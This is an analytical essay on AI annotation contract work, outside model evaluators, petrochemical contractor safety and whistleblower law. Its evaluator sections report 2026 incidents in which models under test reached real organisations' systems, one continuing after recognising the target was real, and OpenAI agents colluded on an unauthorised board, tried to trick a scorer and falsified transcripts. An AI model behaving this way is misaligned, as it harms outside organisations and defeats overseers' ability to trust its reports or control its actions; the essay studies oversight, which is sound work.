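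The number of stumpers is also hard to interpret. A linguist used to submit three or four rubrics a week, but by late 2025 he struggled to produce one, because the model found the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about. His colleagues had the same experience, and the project ended. The model had probably improved in his case, but where target times have been falling, a client could see the same decline because workers no longer have time to look for faults.

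### Secrecy and sudden endings

Katya's first project paused two days after she joined, and Mercor cancelled it a few days later. Hundreds of people had been writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics for it. Longreads quotes the screenwriter Ruth Fowler, who was hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026. If the projects didn't overlap, they averaged less than two weeks each. Mercor told her that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

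In a few days, a worker may notice that a model keeps making a mistake, but hardly has time to find out whether anyone wants to know. Some platforms end the work without telling workers. On Surge AI's platform, workers log in to find a dashboard with no tasks. One man who had been teaching voice models to respond with the right emotion found that the support button no longer worked, so he had no way to tell Surge which kinds of request made the voice sound wrong.

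In November 2025 Mercor ended a project on which about 5,000 people tagged Instagram videos for Meta at $21 an hour. It cited "scope changes" and invited them to do the same job on a new project, Nova, at $16. Only two of the Slack channels remained on Nova. The help room was gone, and workers could no longer message each other directly. Lindsay, an illustrator who took part, also found no team leaders. The labels may have been as good as before, but workers who spotted a fault in the categories no longer had colleagues to confirm it or a manager to report it.

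Confidentiality makes it even harder for workers to compare notes. Those who find out who the client is may not be allowed to tell their colleagues. One Mercor agreement lets them describe the job only in general terms, such as providing expertise to improve models "for a top AI lab". Some are so afraid of breaking these rules that they make up substitutes for project codenames in public forums, such as "Poe" for a project named Raven. An annotator who sees a dangerous medical answer may therefore not know which company to warn, or whether the model is already on sale.

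Developers have weaknesses to hide from competitors. Matthew McMullen, a longtime industry executive, also sees a financial motive for secrecy, because workers who can't prove what they have done can't use it to demand better pay. The vendors often know little themselves. A senior employee at one told Dzieza that developers withhold information from vendors, so vendors inevitably leave their workers uninformed too.

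Several lawsuits accuse the marketplaces of controlling workers like employees while classifying them as independent contractors. Workers filed three class actions against Mercor in the six months before Dzieza's article appeared in March 2026. Surge AI and Scale AI faced similar suits, and Scale AI was settling. One man says he accepted a Mercor project before learning that he would have to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts, and that he risked losing access to the platform if he refused. Mercor told Dzieza that it offers project-based contract work, which can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job.

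The plaintiffs argue, in part, that the companies train people for work they can do only on the companies' platforms. If courts accept training as evidence of control, a marketplace that also holds regular debriefings might strengthen the case against itself. Google has a similar reason to keep its distance from GlobalLogic's raters.

### What vendors learn across laboratories

A marketplace that supplies several competing developers can learn things about each that the others don't know. Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026) reports that Mercor places tens of thousands of experts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. An order for chemists suggests that the client's model is weak in chemistry. Mercor's managers can also see which instructions confuse experts and how long tasks take. If the requests that each model fails on pass through Mercor's systems, managers can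 see those too.

Suppose physicians on separate projects for two developers each find that the developer's model gives the daily maximum of paracetamol as a single dose. Each developer learns only about its own model. Somebody at Mercor could see that both models have the fault, which might point to a common source, such as badly worded leaflets on the web. But that person would have to compare confidential projects and might break a contract by telling either client. Mercor is also unlikely to learn whether either client fixed the problem, unless the next group of physicians finds it harder to make the model err.

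Mercor, which already builds public benchmarks, could write new tests for the kinds of failure it has seen and so share some of this knowledge without exposing a client. A public test of children's medicine doses would help every developer, but Mercor earns its money from private orders and has little reason to give away its best material.

Developers take the risk of leaks seriously. Google and other long-standing customers stopped using Scale AI after Meta invested in it in 2025 and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as part of the deal. About a month later, Scale reportedly laid off 14 per cent of its staff. Wang still chaired Scale's board in July 2026, according to a Scale AI press release (2026), so the customers' caution is understandable even if Scale never passed on anything confidential.

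Scale has since named a former Google Cloud executive as chief executive. Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interprets this as a shift towards selling AI systems to large companies. Late in 2026 Scale cut dozens of jobs in its frontier data team, which helps improve models for major AI developers. According to Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*, a spokesperson said Scale was restructuring the team to suit customers' changing needs and would keep investing in the business. Scale also says its data supports work at many of the leading laboratories, though it doesn't name them.

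The cuts may therefore have had little to do with the customers who left in 2025, but they still removed people who probably knew how the work differed between clients and which mistakes kept recurring. Those people can take their general skills to another vendor, but confidentiality agreements probably prevent them from telling that vendor about a former client's failures. A developer that has left Scale keeps the data it bought, but some of the staff who learned from producing that data now work for neither company.

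Having one vendor serve several developers also creates a security risk. Meta stopped working with Mercor in April 2026 after a data breach, according to IBTimes Australia's summary of the Project Lily investigation. The summary doesn't specify what the breach exposed, and describes it as unconnected to OpenAI's use of Mercor. A marketplace breach that exposed stumpers would give the intruder a list of requests that make the clients' models fail, with experts' explanations of what went wrong.

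## Outside evaluators and the test breaches of 2026

An annotator on a marketplace such as Mercor may not know whose model she is testing, but outside evaluators do. They design their own tests, can follow a failure from the first prompt to the last, and publish some of their results. However, they depend on the developer for access to the model, enough time with it and often permission to publish. In 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the systems of real organisations during tests that Irregular, an Israeli start-up working as an outside evaluator, had helped to run. Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault behind its cases until late July, about three months after the first of them.

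### Access and time

OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to red-team GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, according to the model's system card. One group, the Alignment Research Center, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. OpenAI conceded that no one could judge such abilities reliably until the group had tested the final version and trained it further. The group's evaluation team later became METR, a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models.

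Later evaluators had less time. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving employees and outside testers days for safety checks that had once taken months. Someone who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers found some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work. A tester with a week would probably have missed them and truthfully reported finding nothing.

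A developer can also give evaluators more than access to the model. When METR reviewed a risk report by Anthropic in 2025, it received some existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees. None of the annotators in the earlier cases had comparable access.

### Six runs out of 141,006

In Irregular's tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's network. The network is supposed to be disconnected from the internet, but in some tests it was connected.

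Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account of the breaches. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had left an isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two days later Anthropic began searching 141,006 of its own test runs for signs of internet access. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cyber evaluations. By the next day it had identified six runs in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

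The most serious case involved four runs of Claude Opus 4.7, which obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of an organisation's real data. In all four, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but carried on. This was in the transcripts, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed it. A newer research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real, though Anthropic rightly warns against seeing a trend in three incidents.

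Reading a sample of transcripts would hardly have helped. With only six such runs in 141,006, someone who read 1,000 at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of seeing one. Anthropic found all six within two days because it knew what to search for. It says checking every internet connection before the tests and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

### Who knew, and when

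Google's cases date from May. Irregular told Google about them at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). The public learned of them in September, when Google confirmed a Wall Street Journal report, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Meta had disclosed its case on 5 August and blamed Irregular.

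| | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events | From April | Gap: no reliable date | May |
| Irregular learned | 27 July, from Anthropic | Gap: by late July | Gap: by the end of July |
| Developer learned | 23–24 July | Late July, according to Irregular | End of July, from Irregular |
| Affected organisations learned | Two on 27 July; the third still out of reach on 30 July | Gap: Irregular gives no date | Gap: Google gives no date |
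| Public learned | 30 July | 5 August | 18 September |

Irregular's statement fills in some of the table. In TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*, an Irregular spokesperson says that all relevant labs heard in late July and that the investigation included contacting the affected organisations. TechRadar dates the Meta tests to July, but this is weak evidence because it gives the same month for Anthropic's tests, which began in April. Given that April start, Google's cases were probably not the earliest, though the article suggests they might be.

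It is also unclear what led Irregular to Google's cases. The Irish Times links the discovery to the attack on Hugging Face, but Anthropic's call on 27 July could equally have prompted Irregular to recheck its logs. If Irregular had found Google's cases before that call, it could have warned Anthropic, and the table would reflect much more poorly on Irregular.

The table covers only the first three Anthropic incidents. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the company had reported four cases by the end of September.

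### Blame and disclosure

Each developer described the cause differently. Meta blamed its partner, and Google pointed to a bug in the testing environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with Irregular and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. According to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*, Irregular said Google's cases were the same issue that others had already reported, and that it has fixed the known problems on its side.

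Irregular was in the best position to see that one fault affected several clients, just as Mercor could notice the same medical error in two developers' models. But Anthropic found its cases in its own transcripts without waiting for Irregular. Any developer that holds such transcripts can do the same, so when a partner's mistake lets a model reach the internet, that mistake doesn't explain why the developer failed to notice.

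Google had an argument for not disclosing the incidents publicly. It said that Gemini did no damage and stopped in all three cases once it had reached real companies, and that the three companies knew. It also notified the authorities. The people who most urgently needed the information therefore had it, though perhaps not quickly. But for about seven weeks, while lawmakers were discussing such incidents, nobody else could tell that the problem extended to Google.

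Google also had a good reason to keep quiet about a similar case. After OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their incidents, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that they pause development, so a company that disclosed one risked the same pressure. A legal reporting deadline that was the same for every developer would largely remove that reason for silence.

In Anthropic's cases, the two organisations it reached had noticed nothing. Hugging Face did notice an intrusion and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. The Irish Times links Irregular to this attack as well, but METR describes experiments that OpenAI started itself.

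### METR's six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. METR published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

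According to Anthropic's summary, OpenAI's July disclosure was about models that escaped a test environment. METR's report focuses on how and why the models worked together. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks, and they mainly tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Some also practised falsifying their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications of this kind in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated.

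According to a footnote, several OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to create unauthorised message boards since at least May, two months before the attack. The researchers may have noticed this at the time or worked it out afterwards. If they noticed in May, core staff had already seen a milder form of the failure, and it matters whom they told. METR could not pursue this question because the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and internal investigation.

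That scope consisted of seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked METR to add. It left out earlier incidents during training and a later one in which agents compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure.

According to The Decoder, METR considers an investigation thorough only if investigators can run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI, METR received about 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small parts missing, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers. It could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted, and it did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour. METR could therefore establish in detail what the agents did, but not whether they would do something worse in other circumstances.

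OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR noted in a draft that this set was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and gave it 1,196 chosen by a broader search. METR then expanded and revised its report considerably. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the larger set, but had it refused, the published account would have relied on about a fifth of the transcripts, all picked by the company under investigation.

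People could read only a tiny part of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. Two million tokens is about 1.5 million words, or 100 hours of reading, so 1,300 transcripts of that length would take one person about 65 working years. METR gave most of the work to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, other copies of which had taken part in the attack.

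METR acknowledges that its analysing agents made errors that the team missed for some time, and that they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case the analysis did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. METR found no sign that the model had lied in its analysis, but was not confident that its team would have noticed.

METR took no fee, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It could afford this because it had raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited verbatim quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, compared with more than 100 in the private version. METR says that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in the places METR marks.

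METR wrote that it knew a report could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls in drafting, though it stands by its conclusions. This influence is harder to see in the text than others. METR is in a similar position to a vendor's manager who softens a complaint to keep a contract, except that it needs future access from the client rather than money.

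### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every leading developer give a team of outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing this whatever its competitors did. The evaluators would check that a developer follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

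CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that on 15 October Anthropic began giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly similar to those of its own risk assessment teams. METR may publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess.

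METR is so far the only evaluator with this much freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can publish without permission, while those in the lowest, including the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's consent to publish. The same report describes OpenAI's version as still a promise.

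Embedded evaluators could have made a difference to the Google case, because a team there with METR's terms could have published in August without asking whether the company considered disclosure necessary. But the team would have been less likely to find the breaches in the first place. Anthropic's search in July alone covered 141,006 test runs, far more than six people could read. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs makes this objection in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, where he calls the scheme a pilot. He would still rather have it than not, which seems right, because the developer can't predict what the evaluators will check.

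Redaction is the harder problem. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely state its main conclusions, including that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust.

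Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details would have shown other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his statement). This is a serious argument, though the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial secrets, as he acknowledged.

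McCandlish also said that this assessment began before the embedded scheme and is separate from it. Under the older terms, Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. The new terms let it remove less, but Anthropic's October announcement says it can't publicly share commercially sensitive information about computing power or training. If METR's embedded team reaches a similar conclusion about the speed of research, Anthropic will have to either let it publish the evidence or interpret "model architecture" very broadly to withhold it.

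### Outside audits

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, including some to stop their models from getting into other systems in unintended ways, and an internal team to check that the controls work. They also promised to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator" (*White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, The Western Journal). A committee of independent directors receives the reports and has to ensure that the company fixes any faults.

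The last part improves on most of the arrangements in the earlier cases because it specifies who receives a warning and who must respond. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the government appoints no common auditor and the accord prescribes no single testing method. A company could choose an auditor with a narrow brief and truthfully say it had kept its promise.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may publish | Who may stop a release |
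|---|---|---|---|
| METR's investigation at OpenAI | METR, apart from the free model access | METR, after OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR, if it keeps to its usual policy | METR, with limited redactions | Anthropic |
| SecureBio's narrower reviews | Not public | SecureBio, with Anthropic's permission | Anthropic |
| Auditors under the accord | Not specified, so probably the company | Not specified; reports go to the board committee | The company |

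An audit can still be worthwhile when the company being audited pays for it. Companies pay the accountants who audit their annual accounts, and investors still find the results useful, partly because the law specifies what an auditor must examine and report. No such law covers AI auditors under the accord. If a client dislikes an auditor's findings, the auditor can lose the contract, and the public may never learn why.

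Illinois SB 315 seeks to require outside audits by law. According to The Decoder, Anthropic backed the bill, along with the California and New York transparency laws. A legal duty is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise when an audit becomes awkward. The bill's effect depends on whether the findings go to the state or only to the company, and whether they arrive before the release. An annual audit could easily miss a test that lasts two days.

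The supervisors in Amodei's comparison with banking work inside large banks but belong to public authorities, which can order a bank to change what it does. METR's team can tell Anthropic that a model is dangerous and, within the redaction rules, tell everyone else, but it cannot order Anthropic to wait. Publication may be enough when a company cares about its reputation, but an evaluator's report has more force than internal doubts only if it comes out in time to affect the release. OpenAI's testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update before its release, and OpenAI launched it anyway.

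There is a case against giving such a team a veto. METR's staff are unelected and answer only to their own organisation and its funders. They can also be wrong, as METR showed when it described its errors at OpenAI. A public agency would have better authority to make the decision and could hear the developer's side. The Decoder reports that Amodei has called for an agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models after mandatory outside tests, and that he gave the US aviation regulator as his example.

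By November, Amodei had turned some of this into a proposal for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles, including testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei described Anthropic's own steps as a first move towards following them voluntarily. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi responded that the standards Anthropic wants others to copy are still "woefully inadequate", and that the company encourages its competitors to race for more powerful AI while also encouraging them to be careful. Anthropic had by then opened its offices to METR, but it still decided for itself whether to release a model.

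## Contract workers in US petrochemical plants

Unlike the AI cases so far, the US petrochemical industry has a measurement of how tiered employment affects safety. Its refineries and chemical plants hire outside firms for much of their most dangerous work, and in 1990 researchers asked more than 1,200 workers at these plants about their training and injuries. Contract workers had more accidents than the plants' own employees, largely because they did more of the maintenance. But contract maintenance workers had fewer accidents where their own firm had to report safety problems to the plant's managers.

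### The Pasadena explosion

At about 1 pm on 23 October 1989, a cloud of flammable gas escaped from a plastics plant at Phillips 66's chemical complex in Pasadena, Texas, and exploded. The accident killed 23 people. It also injured more than 130 and caused nearly $750 million in damage, according to *The Phillips 66 Company Houston Chemical Complex Explosion and Fire*, a report to the president by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal regulator of workplace safety.

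The plastic settled in sections of pipe called legs, which could clog. The day before the explosion, a specialist contractor began clearing three of the six legs on one reactor, according to *Phillips 66, Pasadena, USA. 23rd October 1989*, a summary by HSE, the British safety regulator. A valve at the top of each leg, opened and closed by compressed air, kept the reactor's contents away from the people working below. Tests after the accident showed that the air hoses on one valve were connected the wrong way round, so the valve would have been open when the control room switch was set to closed.

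The contractor was Fish Engineering and Construction, which had long worked for Phillips. The only survivors from the immediate area were Fish employees, and Phillips was unable to interview them, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Phillips Homes In on Pasadena Blast Cause*. Phillips had to work from the damaged equipment, without accounts from the people best placed to explain what had happened.

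Four of the dead were also Fish employees. SAFTENG's *The infamous “Process Safety Contractor Safety Study” by the John Gray Institute* notes that the firm had a death at the same site earlier that year. At a congressional hearing, union representatives argued that the industry increasingly relied on contract workers who lacked the training and experience to work safely.

### The survey

OSHA commissioned the John Gray Institute, part of Lamar University in Texas, to find out whether the unions were right. John Wells, Thomas Kochan and Michal Smith wrote the study, which cost $1.3 million. They surveyed plant managers, contractors and workers, and did case studies of nine plants. Contract workers worked 32 per cent of the hours in normal periods and about half during turnarounds, when a plant shuts down for planned maintenance.

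Many plants did not know how often their contract workers got hurt. *Contractor Safety Prequalification* (Philips and Waitzman, 2013) reports that of 243 managers who could supply accident figures for their own employees, 101 had none for contract workers. The researchers therefore needed to ask the workers themselves, and the polling firm Louis Harris telephoned 610 direct employees and 623 contract workers. Well over 90 per cent of the people it contacted took part, but only about a third of plants took part in the survey of direct employees and about a quarter in the survey of contract workers. Plants with bad safety records had a reason to stay out, so the true injury rates may have been higher than the survey found.

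The table combines figures from Philips and Waitzman with those in Oil & Gas Journal's *Improved Contractor Safety Training Urged* (1991). The injury figures are for 1989.

| | Direct employees | Contract workers |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 29 or under | 7% | 32% |
| Did not finish high school | 4% | 21% |
| Five years or less in the industry | 16% | 45% |
| Less than a year with current employer | 4% | 18% |
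| Average safety training | Over 20 hours from the plant | About 9 hours from the contractor and 3 from the plant |
| Had an injury that needed first aid | 16% | 20% |
| Had an injury that needed a doctor | 9% | 15% |
| Had an injury that led to lost time or light duty | 7% | 10% |
| Had an accident of any of these kinds | 19% | 26% |

The survey probably missed more accidents among contract workers than among the plants' own employees. The pollsters asked about accidents over a whole year, and many contract workers had been in the job for only part of it. They also drew names from lists of people at work in April and May 1990, which excluded anyone who had left after a serious injury.

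### Which differences remained

The economist James Rebitzer later analysed the survey data and found no statistically significant difference in accident rates between contract workers and direct employees who did maintenance. An invented example shows how this fits with the overall gap of 26 to 19 per cent. Suppose 30 per cent of maintenance workers and 15 per cent of other workers have an accident each year, whoever employs them. If three-quarters of contract workers do maintenance but only a quarter of direct employees do, the overall rates come to 26 and 19 per cent. Contract workers in this example have more accidents because the plants give them more of the riskier jobs, not because they are more careless.

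When Rebitzer adjusted for other characteristics of the maintenance workers, contract workers with little experience had a significantly higher risk of injury. The estimated risk was also higher for more experienced contract workers, but that difference could be due to chance. *Nonstandard Work Arrangements*, a summary by the CDC, the US public health agency, reports that injury rates were higher, especially in maintenance and turnarounds, but omits how much this depended on experience.

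Workers the plant itself had trained had fewer accidents. So did those under what Rebitzer called close supervision, meaning that the contractor had to report accidents, injuries or safety problems to the plant's managers. Only 28 per cent of contract workers were supervised this way, and their accident rate was about 20 per cent lower, even after Rebitzer controlled for demographic traits, union membership and the plant's training.

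This is the closest thing to a measured effect of a reporting route between a contractor and its client. The accident figures came from the workers, so a plant could not lower them by keeping poor records. But a plant that requires such reports probably takes more care in other ways, and Rebitzer warned that plants that supervise contract workers closely may give them safer jobs. The 20 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that close involvement goes with fewer injuries, but weaker evidence that reporting prevents them.

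### Why plants kept their distance

Suppose a plant engineer knows that the air hoses on a certain valve are easy to mix up. She could spend an afternoon showing the contractor's crew how to connect them, then check their work every day. But if one of them got hurt, his lawyer could use her daily instructions as evidence that the plant was his real employer and owed him compensation. The plant's lawyers therefore advise her to brief the contractor's foreman and leave the training and supervision to him. The foreman knows how to clear a pipe, but he has never seen this reactor. His firm won the job by bidding low, and some of the crew will leave within a year, so it has little reason to pay for long training. The crew therefore gets a shorter course from someone who knows less about the plant than the engineer does.

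The John Gray study identified this fear of becoming a co-employer as a major threat to safety in the industry. It found that 76 per cent of the contractors surveyed said they were mainly responsible for training on the site, and that contract workers' training did less to prevent injuries than direct employees' training. Google keeps its distance from its contract raters for a similar legal reason.

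Cost is another possible explanation, since a plant saves money when someone else does the training. Philips and Waitzman note that some plants traditionally pay for contractors' injury insurance as part of the contract. Those plants have a financial reason to prevent injuries whoever the legal employer is, so comparing their training with that of other plants would help separate the two motives.

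Keeping contractors at a distance also protects companies less than they may expect. After the Pasadena explosion, OSHA proposed penalties of about $5.7 million for Phillips, which owned the reactor, and $730,000 for Fish. In Chemical Processing's *Who's Responsible When a Contractor Gets Killed?*, the safety director Jamil Fazilov says that many companies still wrongly believe their contract shields them, and that OSHA's inspectors look at who controls the hazard.

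### The contractor duties in the 1992 rule

OSHA proposed a rule on managing dangerous chemical processes in July 1990, reopened it for comments after the study, and issued the final version, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), in February 1992. The contractor section covers maintenance, turnarounds, major renovation and specialist work on or next to a dangerous process, but not services such as cleaning or catering. The table compares the proposal, reprinted in OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1991), with the current rule, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*.

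| Duty | Who had it in the 1990 proposal | Who has it under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the contractor about known fire, explosion and toxic hazards | Plant | Plant |
| Ensure that contract workers have the training for the job | Plant | Contractor |
| Ensure that they follow the safety rules | Contractor | Contractor |
| Check the contractor's safety record before hiring it | Nobody | Plant |
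| Log contract workers' injuries in process areas | Nobody | Plant |
| Report hazards found during the work | Nobody | Contractor |

The final rule was stricter in most respects, but it moved the duty to ensure training from the plant to the contractor. The John Gray study had instead recommended that plant managers take responsibility for the safety of everyone on the site. Rebitzer's results also suggest that training by the plant was more valuable than training by the contractor. The rule does not forbid plants to train contract workers, but it gives a legally cautious plant good reason to leave the training to the contractor. The division of duties was still unclear enough thirty years later that a produce company asked OSHA (2022) to explain it.

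The two duties to share information are more promising. If they applied to the invented paracetamol case, the developer would have to tell its vendor that the model sometimes gives a whole day's maximum as a single dose, and the vendor would have to tell the developer about any other dangerous error its annotators found. Few of the AI companies in the earlier cases are known to do either. But the duty to report falls on the contractor as a company, so a worker who spots a hazard may still depend on an employer that doesn't want to annoy its client.

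The rule also requires plants to investigate any incident that caused a catastrophic release or could reasonably have done so. If a contractor's work was involved, the investigating team must include at least one contract employee. The plant must resolve the findings, document what it did and review the report with affected workers, including contract workers. This would have been a considerable improvement at Phillips, which could not interview the survivors from Fish. A plant cannot withhold information from the investigators as a trade secret, though it may ask them to sign a confidentiality agreement.

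### Evidence that the rule worked

Some experts predicted that this rule and a related one from the Environmental Protection Agency would cut accidents by 80 per cent. Philips and Waitzman say that no such reduction occurred, and the researchers they cite blame how companies carried out the rules. A plant can give every contractor a list of hazards without checking that anyone understands it.

There is even less evidence on the contractor duties alone. When Philips and Waitzman reviewed the literature, they found no systematic published study of whether checking contractors' safety records before hiring them reduces injuries. It is also unclear whether contractors reported more hazards after 1992.

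Major accidents are so rare that even a good rule's effect would be hard to detect. Suppose an industry has four disasters in the ten years before a rule and two in the ten years after. If the rule did nothing, six disasters would still split at least that favourably by chance about one time in three. Everyday injuries are common enough to count, but they are a poor guide to the risk of explosions, because a plant can prevent most cuts and falls and still have a valve with its hoses reversed.

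Near misses, such as a gas leak that doesn't catch fire, are better warning signs. The John Gray study found that the industry's injury records left them out, along with fires and explosions that hurt nobody. In *Managing Workplace Safety and Health in the Petrochemical Industry*, Frazier (1991) testified for Congress's audit office in favour of another of the study's recommendations, that plants record injuries to all workers on a site together. The log in the final rule covers only contract workers' injuries in process areas, so it only partly meets this recommendation.

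### Injuries and wrong answers

Workers know when they have burned a hand, so a telephone survey could find accidents that the plants had never recorded. If an annotator approves a chatbot's answer that recommends an overdose of paracetamol, the annotator isn't hurt, but a toddler in another country may be, months later. The doctor who treats the child may never hear that a chatbot suggested the dose. A survey of 1,200 annotators could reveal what they had noticed, but not how many dangerous answers they had missed.

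Plant workers also have a strong personal reason to report a hazard, because it could kill them. Annotators' reasons to report are mostly limited to their conscience and their contract, so a duty to report might achieve less among them than Rebitzer's figure suggests. The comparison is closest where the work harms the annotators themselves. Sama's labellers said that reading graphic text had scarred them mentally, and researchers could survey that kind of injury much as Louis Harris did.

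Hospital cleaning is closer to chatbot work in that a cleaner's mistakes mostly harm other people. The Upjohn Institute cites a 2017 study by Litwin, Avgar and Becker that linked outsourced cleaning to more infections among patients. The researchers could study this because hospitals count infections, even though nobody can trace most of them to a particular unwashed surface.

AI developers have no such count, but they could create one. A developer could hide 200 answers with known dangerous errors among its annotators' ordinary tasks and require half of its vendors, chosen at random, to report any dangerous error directly to the developer's staff. If the two groups of vendors did similar work, the difference in how many of the 200 errors reached the developer would measure the effect of the reporting duty. Choosing the vendors at random would also avoid Rebitzer's problem that the plants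 with close supervision may have been safer to begin with.

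## Who is protected when reporting a failure

If a contract worker's firm stays silent about a hazard, whether at a petrochemical plant or an AI vendor, she has to report it outside the firm, and whistleblower law determines whether the firm may punish her for that. California passed a whistleblower law for AI in 2025, and the European Union extended its general whistleblower law to AI in August 2026. The two laws treat contract workers very differently.

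In a hypothetical case, a Californian developer is a week away from releasing a chatbot. The chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, but it gives working instructions that nobody has published if a user presents the request as an exam question. The developer states in its safety report that the chatbot refused all such requests. Four people have seen the instructions: an engineer at the developer, a vendor's annotator in California, a freelancer in France and a vendor's annotator in Kenya. Each has told a supervisor, and nothing has happened.

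A worker could report a danger or a false statement about it, and in California can have protection for one report but not the other.

### California's two laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. It protects "covered employees", those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", when they report a catastrophic risk to their manager, a covered colleague with authority to investigate, the state's attorney general or a federal authority (*California SB 53 September 2025*, in AGORA's archive of AI laws, 2025). They need reasonable cause to believe what they report, but not proof.

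The law treats a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The nerve agent instructions probably qualify. The 720-milligram dose of paracetamol does not, because it would harm one child at a time and involves none of those three behaviors.

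It is unclear which engineers SB 53's definition covers. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, says the definition could cover everyone who works on information security or only the few people who handle catastrophic risks. An engineer who works on the chatbot's tone and finds the instructions by accident might not be covered.

She could still report the false statement. SB 53 forbids developers to mislead the public about catastrophic risk, and California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation to a government agency or to a superior. If the developer dismisses her afterwards, she has to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The developer must then prove, by the stricter standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have dismissed her anyway. According to a summary by the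 California Senate Judiciary Committee, the general law shifts the burden of proof in the same way.

Only the general law protects an annotator who works for a vendor. SB 53 doesn't specify who must employ a "covered employee", so a lawyer might argue that the term includes a vendor's red teamer. But the ban on retaliation binds only the developer, and the vendor would be the one to dismiss her. LawAI considers contractors outside SB 53's scope, and notes that firms that evaluate models get no protection from retaliation either.

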